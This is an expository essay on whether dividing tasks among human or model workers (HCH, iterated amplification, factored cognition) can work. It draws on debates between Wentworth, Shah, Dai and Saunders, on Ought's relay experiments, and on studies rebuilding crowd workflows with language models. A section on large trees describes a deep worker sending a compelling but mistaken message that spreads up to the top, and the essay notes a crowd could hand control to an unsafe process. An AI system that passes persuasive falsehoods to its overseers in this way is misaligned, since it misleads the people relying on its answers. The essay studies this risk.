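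Someone who shared a house with friends offered a smaller example in support of Wentworth. Early in the Covid pandemic, the housemates spent hours every week negotiating what each person could safely do. They then agreed that everyone would estimate the infection risk of their own activities and pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. This greatly reduced the negotiating. The housemates had trusted one another to be honest all along, but it had taken time to work out how much an activity mattered to one person and how much risk it put on the others. The example also shows that a good rule can remove much of that work, which leaves some hope for a well-designed workflow.

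### Why imitators of people would inherit the problem

Wentworth extends his argument from human organisations to AI because HCH-like systems are meant to be built from models trained to imitate people. He gives GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, as an example of an imitator. Researchers chose this design because they hope that a system made of human-like steps will be safer than one trained in some other way. If the models behave like people, Wentworth argues, an organisation of them should go wrong in the ways that organisations of people do.

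The argument is most convincing for a model that responds as a person with ten minutes would. A model that reads faster or knows far more than a person matches the human case less closely. Rohin Shah and Wei Dai, who also write on AI alignment, object that copies working for a common goal would avoid some of the problems human colleagues have. Wentworth agrees that a single effort to develop a sophisticated way of working together could serve all the copies, but thinks anyone who relies on this should test it with people.

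He is less persuaded that an enormous tree could do things no human organisation can. In his experience bureaucracies get worse as they grow, and he sees no particular reason to expect this trend to reverse at a far larger size.

### Persuasive messages in a large tree

Wentworth argues that size also brings a danger. A worker deep in an HCH tree might ignore its subquestion and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, followed by a compelling but mistaken argument. If each worker above finds the argument convincing and passes it on, the message reaches the top even though nobody meant to mislead anyone.

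This is a selection effect like those *Unconscious Economics* describes in markets. When a website pays video makers per view, some will deliberately write more sensational titles. But even if nobody changes how they write, the makers whose titles were already sensational will get more views and more influence. In an HCH tree, workers choose which parts of the answers below them to include in their own, so messages that people like to repeat are more likely to be passed up the tree.

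Some arithmetic shows how this could happen. The ten-level tree described earlier has 59,049 questions in its bottom layer. If one in 10,000 workers in that layer produces a mistaken message of this kind, about six such messages will start up the tree. To reach the top, each must be repeated by ten readers in turn. A message that half of readers would repeat has about a 0.1% chance of reaching the top, while one that 95% would repeat has about a 60% chance. The tree therefore removes most of the weakly persuasive mistakes but often lets through the few that almost everyone falls for.

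Ordinary human habits could add to the effect. Wentworth expects workers to leave out evidence against their own answers without quite meaning to, to avoid tests that might prove them wrong, and to blame other parts of the tree when something fails. Leaving out that evidence makes an answer more convincing and so more likely to spread.

The arithmetic leaves out several things that would help. Good arguments are often persuasive too, and selecting for persuasiveness does harm only when a persuasive argument is wrong. A worker who asked whether car journeys got slower and got an urgent message meant for somebody else could throw it away. Wentworth says he would be much more optimistic if workers could run experiments, because a failed experiment can stop an attractive mistake. He also thinks a group that knew about the danger might be able to guard against it, though he isn't confident.

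The mechanism remains a conjecture about very large trees. The relay offers no example of it, because the error that lasted through 41 players was a line of code that nobody noticed, not a claim that everybody found convincing. Rare messages also have far fewer chances to arise in a pipeline with a few dozen calls than in a tree with tens of thousands of workers.

### The lawyer and the business owner

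Wentworth also applies his argument to teams of two. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, had proposed experiments that pair a non-expert with a model that has expertise in some field, to see whether together they can do as well as a human expert. Cotra thought the outcome was uncertain, but Wentworth thought it was predictable because non-experts have been working with experts for centuries.

Wentworth's example is a business owner who knows what the business wants from a contract but knows little law, and so works with a lawyer who knows little about the business. He expects an owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a much better contract than the two of them together. He also compares a product designer who can program with one who works with an engineer, and a borrower who understands mortgages with one who relies on a well-meaning salesman. He has seen the difference himself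 in software and mortgages.

Businesses would gain a lot from closing this gap and haven't found a general way to do it, so it is reasonable to expect the gap to be hard to close. The size of the loss is less certain, because Wentworth reports his own observations without measurements.

He also holds the pair to a higher standard than amplification does, by comparing them with one person who has both kinds of knowledge. An owner who can't become a lawyer cares whether hiring one produces a better contract than writing it alone, and it usually does. Amplification likewise requires only an improvement over working alone, so the pair could fall well short of the ideal expert and still succeed.

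### Leaky abstractions

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, responded to Wentworth's post by arguing that all abstractions leak, including the ones engineers use to divide up a design. To divide a design, a team needs an abstraction of each part, meaning a description brief enough that people working on other parts can use it without knowing how the part works inside. Programmers say an abstraction leaks when the hidden details turn out to matter.

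He accepts that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could alone. But in the teams he has worked on, this happened only because the members kept explaining things to one another until each understood much of the others' work. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each could not have replaced them, because they would have followed task descriptions that later proved unwise, and nobody would have understood the project well enough to correct those descriptions.

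In his last job, Byrnes often sketched algorithms, studied the specifications of lasers and computer chips, and worked out what users needed, although he was not the best person on the team at any of these. He did all three because the solution to a problem in one part of the project often lay in another. Sometimes the best way to fix a laser problem was to change the algorithm. A chip problem might disappear once somebody realised that users needed something slightly different from what the team had assumed.

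Someone whose whole task is to find a better laser will never suggest changing the algorithm, so the project will miss the cheaper solution even if the worker does the task perfectly. A more capable worker would not necessarily do better, because the instructions rule that solution out. This argument therefore carries over to language models more readily than the arguments about reading time or office habits. It applies to any worker who sees only one part of the job when the best solution lies in another part. The evidence for how often that happens is one engineer's experience, mostly with hardware. The encyclopedia articles that crowds wrote section by section suggest that it happens much less in some other kinds of work.

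A team could avoid many of these problems by finding a better way to divide the project. *The Plan − 2023 Version* describes a conversation where one person suggests splitting big projects among groups that need to consult each other only about a few limited matters, such as the budget for building space. Another replies that this sounds great if you already have a good way to split the problem. Finding one usually requires learning how the parts affect each other, and a worker with ten minutes and one subquestion would struggle to do that.

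Wentworth accepts that division works well in some places, such as production lines and competitive markets. But he thinks an approach to AI alignment would need to divide almost everything, since one subproblem that can't be divided is enough to make it fail. He says he would be much more optimistic about dividing mathematics than anything that involves the real world. Even in mathematics, though, Ought's volunteers solved only four of 40 problems.

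## The case that model workers differ too much for the prediction to hold

Before anyone had played the relay, Rohin Shah predicted that it would go badly, but he is more hopeful than Wentworth about dividing work among AI systems. Replying to Wentworth's post, he argued that a tree of models would differ from a human organisation because its workers could share the goal of the task, all follow one carefully developed way of working, and be vastly more numerous. If these differences remove the main causes of human failure, a pipeline of models may manage tasks that people couldn't do by dividing the work.

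### Workers who share a goal

Shah thinks most people in a typical bureaucracy do not seem to be working towards the goals it exists to pursue. Paid crowds fit this description well. In *Being A Turker*, Martin, Hanrahan and colleagues (2014) describe members of a forum for Mechanical Turk workers as economic actors who work out which jobs and requesters are worth their while. Someone who thinks this way has a reason to add one character to an error-filled paragraph and collect the fee. A model worker collects no fee, so failures that came from saving effort may not carry over. Training could still teach a model its own shortcuts if it rewarded answers that only looked complete.

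Wentworth asked why a model trained to imitate people would be any different from people. Shah replied that he had in mind an AI system of roughly human competence that simply tries to do the task, not a simulated person. Developers might train it on human demonstrations of the task or reward it for what people prefer, and hope it didn't pick up people's other desires. Shah admitted that this leaves open how to produce such a system, which he considered the hard part but a separate question from whether a group of such systems could work together. He added that even if the systems did have human desires, they would be identical copies and so would have less office politics.

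Wentworth then said he had mostly been thinking of selection effects, such as persuasive mistakes spreading up a tree, which don't depend on anyone being selfish. Shah agreed that these could become a major problem, but he knew of no great real-world evidence that they alone are enough to make teams not worth having.

Different goals may explain many failures of paid crowds, but they explain little of what went wrong in the relay, because its volunteers presumably wanted to solve their problem.

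### A protocol worked out once

A human organisation must develop a way of working and teach it to every member. Shah points out that developers who use one model for every position do this work only once. Suppose a protocol for splitting questions, writing notes and checking answers takes 500 hours to develop, and a person needs 20 hours to master it. An organisation of 1,000 people then spends 20,500 hours, nearly all of it on teaching. Developers using copies of one model spend the 500 hours plus whatever it takes to get that model to follow the protocol. With the same total hours, they can develop a much more sophisticated protocol. Reusing it still takes some computation, because the model must read the instructions on each call unless training has already built them in.

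Wentworth found this argument more convincing than the other two, though he remained moderately sceptical. He replied that if the protocol is what would make an HCH-like system outperform existing institutions, proposals should make it much more central. He also asked for tests with people. He credited Ought with some testing of this kind and knew of nobody else doing it.

Shah thought, though without high confidence, that the relay's players could have done significantly better by agreeing on a protocol beforehand. They had to invent their brackets and strikethroughs while being timed, and most played too few rounds to improve. This lack of preparation and practice explains the relay's result better than a difference in goals does.

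It explains less about paid crowds, because their workflows already had protocols. Bernstein and colleagues designed Find-Fix-Verify once, and every worker followed it. Paid workers differ from models in how much instruction they will accept. Few people would study ten pages of guidance to earn 8 cents, but a program can include those pages in every call to a model.

One commenter suggested going much further, with perhaps 90% or 99% of the work in a tree going into designing incentives, monitoring other workers and improving how they reason, and the rest into the question itself. Human projects could never afford this, but a tree of cheap copies might. Wentworth answered that the tree would have to do all that extra work itself, and that this seems about as difficult as the alignment problem the tree was supposed to help solve.

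Both men also imagined groups of copies of themselves. Shah thought his copies would do far better than he would alone, as long as they had time to get used to a protocol and adapt it. Wentworth thought his would do fine, mainly because they wouldn't put very many copies to work. They would refuse to run an HCH tree and instead form small teams, talk on forums and offer bounties for solutions. He therefore objects more to the tree than to the copying, which he calls a potential game changer.

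He also warns against trusting such pictures. Most people probably believe that an organisation made up of copies of themselves would outperform existing ones, and he expects most of them are wrong.

### Trees larger than any organisation

Shah's argument from size starts with a model that can ask two subquestions. After 100 rounds of amplification and distillation, the result approximates a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The number of agents passes the world's population at around the 33rd round. Shah expects the approximation to be relatively bad, but he thinks an organisation of that size could use strategies that no human organisation could. He offers this mostly as a reason to distrust confident intuitions about what HCH could never do.

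Wentworth, who expects bureaucracies to get worse as they grow, answered that one can always claim things will change at some enormous size, so the claim needs other support. Shah conceded that size is a reason for optimism only if a small group at least slightly outperforms one individual, a medium group outperforms a small one, and so on. He expects this to hold because of the other differences, and because he thinks well of small teams in the real world.

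His argument from size therefore holds only if a typical round improves the answers. If every round made answers 1% better, a hundred rounds would multiply their quality by 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, whereas a hundred rounds that each made them 1% worse would leave about 37% of the original quality. Real gains are unlikely to be this constant.

The evidence from ordinary workplaces is mixed. One commenter guessed, from a handful of mostly programming projects, that the value a team creates grows with the square root of its size, so that 100 people would create ten times as much as one. Each new member would still help, but less than the one before. But this guess is about how much work a team gets done, and a team can write ten times as much software and still be unable to answer a question that none of its members can answer alone.

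Another commenter argued that the comparison with people gets weaker as training goes on, because agents near the top of the tree come from later rounds and should be more capable than those below. On this view, a group can fail on an important problem without undermining the method, provided the next round does better. This is a fair reply to anyone who judges amplification by its first round, but accepting it means giving up some of the reassurance that led researchers to want human-like workers.

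Shah later added a difference unrelated to the workers. Large organisations have to follow outside rules that small teams can ignore, and he presumed that a tree of models would not have to follow such rules. Someone replied that safety measures, such as requiring every worker to keep its reasoning readable, might have the same effect. Shah expected developers to take more care over their feedback than outsiders take over their rules, but he was unsure whether requiring readable reasoning would itself hinder the models.

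### Shah's forecast of the relay

When Shlegeris proposed the relay in 2017, he used Project Euler problem 62 as his example. The task is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to make exactly five cubes, including itself. For exactly three, the answer is 41,063,625, which is 345 cubed. Shlegeris was 75% confident that he could solve the problem in five hours.

Shah replied on Facebook that ten-minute turns seemed nearly impossible for this problem. He predicted a slowdown of more than 50 times, which on Shlegeris's estimate comes to over 250 hours of work, or 1,500 players. His intuition was that the relay would never finish unless one player was an expert who could solve the problem in a single turn. He added that this intuition was flawed because it didn't account for clever strategies players might develop, though he expected those to take a long time. A 45-minute problem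 seemed much more feasible to him. He thought the fifth player might well ignore everyone's notes, work out the answer and leave later players to write the code.

The relay's results fit the general direction of this forecast but did not test its most striking number, 1,500. Even the 41-player chain fell far short of that. Ought chose shorter problems, closer to Shah's easier case, for which he was quite uncertain of the slowdown. The lone solver Shah imagined resembles the story Wentworth heard from a participant, but not the published account of Prize Strings.

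Shah also says he would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns, even on somewhat harder problems. He found no record of having said so at the time, so this part is hindsight. But the arithmetic supports him. If a ten-minute turn has a slowdown of 50, reading takes 9.8 minutes of it. With the same reading time, a 30-minute turn leaves about 20 minutes for work, and the slowdown falls to about 1.5. Harder problems would come with longer notes, which would reduce that gain.

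Shlegeris had asked how the slowdown would vary with turn length, and guessed that ten-second turns would be impossible and two-week turns quite a bit easier. The relay used only one turn length, so it couldn't test this. For models, the nearest equivalent to a longer turn is a call in which the model can read and use more text, and researchers can measure how well models do that.

### What a predicted failure shows

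Wentworth had suggested that people who still believed in dividing problems either didn't know the evidence or were ignoring it. Shah mentions his forecast in response. He knew what was likely to happen and remained hopeful, so ignorance can't explain his view.

An experiment helps decide between two views only if they lead to different expectations about the result. Suppose a believer in factored cognition gives the relay a 90% chance of failing and a sceptic gives it 98%. An observer who starts out undecided between them should put the chance that the sceptic is right at about 52% after a failure, and the chance that the believer is right at about 83% after a success. For this observer, the relay's failure is weak evidence, though a success would have been strong evidence. The failure should count for much more with people who had expected the relay to succeed.

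A correct forecast of failure is not evidence that the method works elsewhere, though, and Shah's reason for the forecast somewhat weakens his own position. He wrote that explaining things is hard even between two copies of himself when one knows the answer and the other doesn't. If that is true, making the workers identical would leave much of the problem unsolved, and he would have to rely mainly on longer turns and better protocols.

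Ought's *Progress update* (2018), published a month after the games ended, calls both the relay and the question-tree sessions exploratory, meant to refine the software, the strategies and the choice of questions rather than to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who co-founded Ought, said that it ran small experiments to get good feedback on the set-up, which changed a lot from week to week. When a reader asked Goldhaber what the relay had taught him about the larger question, he replied that there wasn't much to conclude, because the difficulty might have come from the problems, the teams or the software.

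### If everyone agrees and labour is free

Wei Dai argued that human organisations have two problems that an HCH tree does not. Real people have different interests, even when most of them consciously want to help, and they are expensive, so organisations must economise on them. He asked, as a challenge, which inefficiency of human organisations would remain in an HCH tree.

Dai's confidence that differing interests matter comes from economics. Economists argue that large firms exist, instead of everyone working as an independent contractor, partly because it is costly to make and enforce deals between people who want different things. Dai argues that these theories would fail if everyone wanted the same thing, because most of the inefficiencies they describe would disappear. He is himself quite sceptical of HCH, but he complained that Wentworth was too confident, or hadn't explained why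 problems in human institutions should reappear in such a different setting.

Wentworth replied to the point about free labour that if extra coordinators helped a great deal, organisations would hire them until coordinators took up the largest share of the budget, and most don't. He conceded that managers do the hiring and may avoid coordinators who would compete with them for influence. He also gave Dai's point some weight because very good coordinators are extremely expensive.

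Wentworth's main answer concerned credit assignment, or working out which contributions led to a good or bad result. Dai saw this chiefly as a problem of incentives, because everyone in a human organisation gains by claiming more credit than they deserve. Wentworth thinks the lack of information matters at least as much. Suppose a tree of honest workers reaches the wrong verdict on the bus-lane report. Thirty answers went into it, and each looks reasonable to somebody who has read only one page. Finding the faulty answer may take someone who has seen both page 12 and page 80. Likewise, nobody in the 41-player relay needed to hide the faulty line of code for it to survive.

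Wentworth used prices to make the same point. Economists usually justify prices as a way to get people with different goals to cooperate, but a price also carries information about how much something is worth elsewhere, which would be useful even to a group with one goal. The housemate who described the Covid charge gave a second example, from the small team at Lightcone. When one member wants another to stay late for a meeting, move desks or change a deadline, they often negotiate a price and go ahead only if both accept it. Sometimes a request seems plainly right until the other person names a much higher price than expected, which reveals a drawback the first person hadn't seen.

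Dai didn't dispute these examples. He added that selfish people would misstate their prices, which would prevent some deals that would benefit both sides. He also replied that slow, detailed work is not necessarily a problem for HCH, which has an unlimited supply of workers.

Free labour can replace some missing information. A hundred-page report has 4,950 pairs of pages, so if one worker reads each pair, somebody will see pages 12 and 80 together. At the 8 cents that Bernstein and colleagues paid for a Find task, this would cost about $400. Few buyers would pay that to check one claim, but cheap model calls might make it practical. The number of combinations grows quickly, however, with 161,700 sets of three pages and nearly four million sets of four. Somebody must also pick the one important reply out of thousands, and Wentworth notes that it is hard to tell whose answer is best without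 knowing a lot of the context. Extra copies of a model are less useful as judges if they share the same blind spots.

Research on human teams supports Wentworth's claim that information can go missing without bad motives. Cramton's *The Mutual Knowledge Problem and Its Consequences for Dispersed Collaboration* studied 13 teams whose members worked in different places. It traces their difficulties to failures of mutual knowledge, which is knowledge that people share and know they share. Members failed to pass on or remember background information, some knew things that others didn't, and they had trouble conveying which points mattered. Copies of one model should avoid some of these problems because they begin with the same general knowledge, although they don't begin with the same knowledge of a particular report.

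One reader thought that Wentworth relied too heavily on comparisons with people and their institutions, and suggested computer programs or insects as alternatives. The reader thought the lawyer and the business owner, like the designer and the engineer, have trouble because communication between two human brains is slow. Models can exchange text much faster than people can. But the difficulty in the bus-lane example was deciding what to include, and faster communication doesn't solve that.

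### Saunders's trained worker

William Saunders, another researcher on amplification, argued that people reach the wrong conclusions about HCH when they picture the people in it as Mechanical Turk workers. He described three versions of the person in the tree, whom he called Bob.

In the crowd version, someone hires Bob online to fill one place in the tree and gives him no special preparation. Any confidence in the system depends on Bob's good intentions and ordinary human reasoning.

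In the second version, which has no Bob, a research team led by Alice writes down 100 million possible questions that it claims cover all human reasoning. For each question, the team adds the subquestions to ask and simple code for combining the answers. Each "worker" is then just a lookup in the resulting table.

In the third version, Bob returns and works from a manual. Alice's team has studied how to split questions, run many experiments with people like Bob, and written rules that he learns carefully. The team also monitors his work. This version needs Bob because the full table would be too large to write down. Saunders compares him to a translator, who can learn to translate any ten-word English sentence into German even though nobody could list the translations of all of them.

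The worker with the manual differs from a crowd worker mainly in the preparation behind each answer. Saunders, writing about safety, argued that a crowd of well-meaning people could still hand control to an unsafe process, by accident or on purpose, unless somebody had designed the system to prevent it. Preparation also matters for capability. Soylent's workers and the relay's players had a short set of instructions at most, so we can infer little from their failures about workers who have mastered a detailed manual.

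A commenter on Saunders's post pointed out that human reasoning was appealing partly because researchers wouldn't have to foresee and solve every problem in advance, and that a table or a strict manual seems to bring that burden back. Saunders agreed to some extent, but replied that a person with a manual can still notice a typo in a question and answer it sensibly, while a table would fail unless its makers had included that typo.

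It is also unclear whether anyone could write the manual. Stuhlmüller later said that Ought's presentation of factored cognition had involved a sleight of hand. Its examples showed how to split fairly concrete problems, such as rough numerical estimates. For problems far beyond the overseer, the manual would have to teach general methods for learning and reasoning with concepts, which seem harder to get right. Saunders's comparison gives a good reason not to treat crowd failures as final, but it assumes a manual that can teach those methods.

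### What could count against amplification

In a separate discussion of Ought's plans, a reader suggested that iterated amplification might work even if no experiment with people could demonstrate it. The example was solving the hardest exercise in a textbook with participants who had little time and hadn't read the book. The researcher who replied agreed and didn't expect a small number of people to manage this without additional tricks. Ought had talked from early on about reaching larger trees by automating some of the splitting or storing strategies for reuse.

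This argument is reasonable given how quickly a tree of questions grows. A tree that splits every question in two for 20 levels has 1,048,576 questions in its bottom layer. At ten minutes each, they would take one person about 175,000 hours, or nearly 90 years of full-time work. If a problem needs a tree of that size, a failed attempt by a few dozen volunteers can't show that the tree wouldn't work.

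However, the same reasoning could excuse any failure. The researcher replied that Ought tended to try things whose success would support a case for safety, rather than things whose failure would show that factored cognition doesn't work. This is a sensible way to find a method, but it produces few results that could count against one. A reader of a later report by Ought said that those experiments with people did not seem very conclusive either.

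Shah's concession about size concerns groups small enough to study, so it suggests a fairer test. An experimenter could give two people the same question and 15 minutes each, but give one of them a few helpers, who would each also get 15 minutes and see only a subquestion. The time limit is essential because it restricts how much any one person does. Without such a restriction, as Wentworth's discussion with another commenter shows, a group of 100 can always match its best member by letting that person do everything.

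The participants would need a good protocol and enough practice that their results stop improving, because the relay had neither. If people with helpers still gave no better answers than people without them across many kinds of question, the case for amplification with human-like workers would lose its starting assumption, and a larger tree would not restore it. A positive result would support only the first step, because errors might still build up over later rounds, or the harder questions might be difficult to split.

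Wentworth's position is not easy to test either. When the same commenter asked what would change his mind, Wentworth said it might change if none of his examples of failed coordination had really happened, or if all of them were extremely unusual. A more practical way to challenge him would be to show that helpers measurably improve results, especially on tasks that weren't chosen for being easy to divide.

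Believers in amplification could discount negative results from human experiments because models differ from people, but the larger that difference, the less they can rely on human successes too. The evidence then has to come from experiments with models. Stuhlmüller describes how Ought moved towards such experiments with Elicit, a research assistant that splits a scientific question into subquestions, finds relevant papers, answers from their abstracts and combines the results. His standard is that divided systems should do at least as well as end-to-end systems, which developers train directly on the whole task. Whatever a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ agents might achieve, developers would have little reason to use divided systems that kept falling short of that standard in fair comparisons.

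## The case for reusing crowd workflow designs and testing each with models

Researchers in human-computer interaction and databases have run small comparisons of the kind Stuhlmüller asks for, testing a system that divides the task against a single request to the same model. What crowd results show about models matters less to them than to Shah or Wentworth. They treat more than a decade of crowd research as a source of designs to try, each of which has to be measured again once models do the steps.

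Reusing crowd workflow designs makes sense because crowd workers and models share some weaknesses. Both sometimes give poor answers and have trouble with long instructions, and a small change of wording can alter their answers. In *Revisiting Prompt Engineering via Declarative Crowdsourcing*, Parameswaran, Shankar and colleagues propose treating a model like a crowd worker and managing it with methods developed for crowds. Their approach is declarative, a database term meaning that the user states the desired result and software plans the steps. To sort 500 complaints by urgency, for example, the software might have the model rate each complaint or compare two at a time, depending on the budget. It could also check the answers for contradictions, such as the model putting A above B, B above C and C above A.

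Parameswaran and colleagues tried their approach on sorting, finding records that refer to the same thing, and filling in missing values. They call these case studies preliminary. All three jobs consist of many small, similar decisions, so they are closer to ranking photographs than to checking the bus-lane report. Evidence on more varied jobs comes from people who rebuilt whole crowd workflows with models.

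### Seven workflows as a course assignment

*LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a spring 2023 course assignment at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student chose a published crowd workflow and rebuilt it with text-davinci-003, the most capable OpenAI model available when the instructor designed the assignment. Each student also wrote a single prompt asking the same model to do the whole task, and compared it with the workflow on at least three test inputs.

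Three classmates scored how faithful each rebuilt workflow was to the original, and a workflow counted as correct if its average score was above three out of five. A workflow counted as better than the single prompt if the student who built it preferred its output on most of the test inputs.

| Workflow | How it divides the work | Rebuilt | Correct | Better than one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
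| Map-Reduce | Splits a task, hands out the parts, merges the results | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| HumorTool | Writes satire through a set of small steps | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Iterative Process | Has each worker build on earlier workers' ideas | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Microtasking | Sorts a list through small comparisons | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Find-Fix-Verify | Finds wordy passages, shortens them, checks the edits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Price-Divide-Solve | Splits steps until each is simple, then solves them | 1 | 1 | 1 |
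| Task Paraphrase | Labels the roles in a sentence through plain questions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 19 | 16 | 10 |

The rows add up to 19 rebuilt workflows, although the text of the 2025 version reports 20 submissions. Each of the seven original workflows had at least one rebuilt version that was both correct and better than the single prompt, so a model could carry out all of them.

It is much less clear that dividing the work helped. Ten of the 19 rebuilt workflows came out ahead. If dividing the work made no difference, and each student had three test inputs and no ties, each workflow would have an even chance of winning on at least two inputs, so we would expect between nine and ten to come out ahead. Map-Reduce, the kind of plan behind the crowd's New York articles, won in three of four cases, but that is too few cases to show that it is a better design than the others.

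The students chose their own test inputs and criteria and then graded both of their solutions. Someone who has spent hours building a workflow may be inclined to prefer it, which would make the score of ten too high. Clumsy prompts could also have made good designs look poor, making the score too low. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the students' work varied greatly with their effort and expertise, and that the sample was too small for a statistical analysis to show much.

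The model is also long out of date. A stronger one would probably follow each step more reliably, but it would also do better when given the whole task at once. The assignment can't show which approach would improve more.

### Instructions that suit one kind of worker

The students' notes on what went wrong are more useful than the scores because they show which parts of a crowd design depended on the workers being human.

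People leave things out without being told to. In Map-Reduce, whoever writes the final paragraph has to drop redundant or out-of-place facts, and the crowd version never needed a separate step for this. The models tended to keep everything they received. One student's essay, written with Price-Divide-Solve, described a university's mascot as both a Scot and an owl because two subtasks had produced different answers and the model used both. HumorTool offers eight small steps and lets workers select and order the ones that suit the joke. Only one of the four students who rebuilt it noticed this and cut the plan to four steps. The others concluded that eight steps produced too much material.

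Models also had trouble weighing several demands in one instruction. When a student asked a model to find every kind of writing problem at once, it focused on spelling and missed wordy passages, although the purpose was to shorten the text. Wu and colleagues think people balance such demands unconsciously, while a model needs to be told which one comes first.

Models responded well to requests for something "different" or "more diverse". In the crowd version of the Iterative Process, workers who saw earlier ideas tended to stay close to them. The students' models also drifted towards a single theme, but an instruction to avoid the earlier ideas was enough to counter this. Wu and colleagues doubt that such a simple request would work on people.

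This advantage may not be dependable. In *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues gave a later model a list of suggestions it had already made and told it to avoid them, but its new suggestions seemed to resemble the old ones more. They suspect this happened because the prompt was too long and asked for two things at once. Neither observation comes from a controlled test, so a designer would need to check either one on their own model before relying on it.

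A designer who copies only the written instructions of a crowd workflow loses the constraints that its interface enforced. In the Find stage of Soylent, workers selected a passage with the mouse, so whatever they chose was certain to be in the text. A model writes the passage out again and may reword it, which makes it hard to put the edit back in the right place. One student had to add a rule that the passages must be present in the original.

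Designers' beliefs about models also matter. Two of the three students who rebuilt Find-Fix-Verify dropped the vote on the finished edits. One explained that models do not have the variability and errors of human workers. Wu and colleagues consider this mistaken, since the same prompt can produce a different result each time it runs. Because most of the students tested a version without the vote, the single win for Find-Fix-Verify is a poor measure of the original design.

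### Three workflows rebuilt with more care

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues kept the repeated attempts and the voting when they rebuilt Soylent. They also rebuilt Cascade, a crowd workflow that sorts items into a tree of categories, and Mechanical Novel, a short-story system in which workers alternate between choosing a goal and making edits. They used gpt-3.5-turbo throughout and compared each workflow with single prompts.

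Cascade originally gave each worker eight items and asked for a category for each. The model wrote categories meant to cover several items at once, so the new version gives it one item at a time. Many of the categories were still too broad, and rewording the prompt didn't help. A few lines of ordinary code solved the problem by deleting any category whose name contained "and", "or", a comma or a slash.

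The workflow then produced larger trees than a single prompt did, with 19 to 24 categories compared with two to eight, and misplaced items at about the same rate. Its clearest advantage was that it lost no items from the list and could not invent any, because it handled them one by one. About 84% of the trees from single prompts left out at least one item, and 129 such trees contained 51 items that were not on the list. This benefit comes from the workflow's structure and needs no special skill from the worker, so there is good reason to expect something similar with other models, although the benefit would be smaller for a model that never loses items.

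Soylent needed more changes. The model did better with separate prompts for editing, merging and deleting, which people had done in a single step. It sometimes proposed to shorten phrases that were not in the text, and it altered quotations, which nobody had needed to tell the crowd to leave alone. Code now checks that each phrase exists, that its replacement is shorter and that no quotation has changed. Crowd verifiers had checked edits for grammar and for changes in meaning. The grammar check became less important because the model's edits were mostly fluent, but the model had trouble recognising when an edit had changed the meaning of a sentence.

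Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the model's edits directly with the crowd's on the five texts from the original Soylent study. The crowd introduced grammatical errors, while the model made almost none. Both versions had abrupt transitions, because both the crowd and the model edited the parts of a text separately. This is one of the few cases where crowd workers and a model produced the same fault on the same texts, and it supports the view that dividing the text causes the fault. The model edited whole sentences more often than the crowd did. It edited 36 whole sentences and 12 phrases, while the crowd edited 12 whole sentences and 42 phrases.

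A single prompt joined sentences more smoothly but gave the writer little control. When asked simply to shorten articles of more than 500 words, the model returned about 126 words on average. The divided workflow was better at light trimming and kept more of the writer's voice. A single prompt describing all the Find-Fix-Verify steps produced the same pattern of results as the divided workflow in less than half the time, but it was consistently less accurate at reaching a requested length.

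In the story workflow, the model's suggestions for improving a draft were generic and repetitive at first. Three added checks rejected nearly half of the suggestions because they repeated an earlier one, the story already followed them, or they were actually new story text. The remaining suggestions were more varied than those from single prompts.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then asked crowd workers to choose between the stories. The divided version won 137 of 200 votes for originality and 124 for imagery, but lost narrowly on coherence and plot. Overall, it won 112 to 88. If the votes were independent and the two sets of stories equally popular, a split at least that uneven would occur about 10% of the time, so the overall preference is weaker evidence than the result for originality.

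All three workflows used far more computation than a single prompt, though they were much faster than the crowds where both times are known.

| Workflow | Model calls per run | Time per run | Time for a single prompt | Time with a crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 18,898 | 44 minutes | 24 seconds | 43 hours for three lists |
| Soylent | 127 | 105 seconds | 9 seconds | 44 to 489 minutes |
| Mechanical Novel | 2,398 | 24 minutes | 22 seconds | Not reported |

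Some of the changes were made because gpt-3.5-turbo could take in only a limited amount of text at once. Soylent had to work through ten sentences at a time, and the stories had four scenes instead of six. A designer with a current model could probably undo these changes. Other changes, such as splitting a step that contains several demands or leaving a check to ordinary code, address the model's behaviour, and only a new test can show whether a newer model still needs them.

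Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that crowd work strategies transfer directly to models, but that the ways of carrying them out often have to change. For example, checking intermediate results is a strategy that can be carried out with a vote, a second model or a line of code. Three case studies are too few to support the claim that the strategies transfer directly. The researchers also reached their final versions by trial and error, looking at intermediate results and fixing what failed. Part of the success was therefore due to their work, just as part of the crowd's success with the news story was due to the people who kept revising its plan.

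### GPT-4 against a well-run crowd

Rebuilding a workflow tests the plan and the worker together. Researchers have mostly used labelling tasks to compare workers on a single step. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) cites several findings that models match or surpass crowd workers on many language tasks.

Crowdsourcing researchers objected that many of these comparisons were unfair to the crowd. Some relied on data that was online before the model's training ended, so the model may have been trained on it. Others used individual workers' answers, although serious crowdsourcing projects remove careless workers and combine several people's answers.

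He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, set out to run a crowdsourcing pipeline properly. They took 200 abstracts of biomedical papers published in 2022 or later, after GPT-4's training data ended, and split them into 3,177 segments. The 415 Mechanical Turk workers who took part first had to pass a qualifying task, then labelled segments as background, purpose, method, finding or other. The researchers released the work in four batches, labelled ten abstracts in each batch themselves, and used their own labels and other signs to identify and remove poor workers. Each segment received labels from 20 workers using a basic interface and 20 using a more advanced one, and the researchers combined the labels with eight different algorithms.

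The best of the resulting crowd pipelines was right 81.5% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 83.6% of the time. The gap of about 67 segments is small but statistically significant. The comparison gives the crowd an advantage, because He and colleagues could pick its best combination of interface and algorithm after seeing the results.

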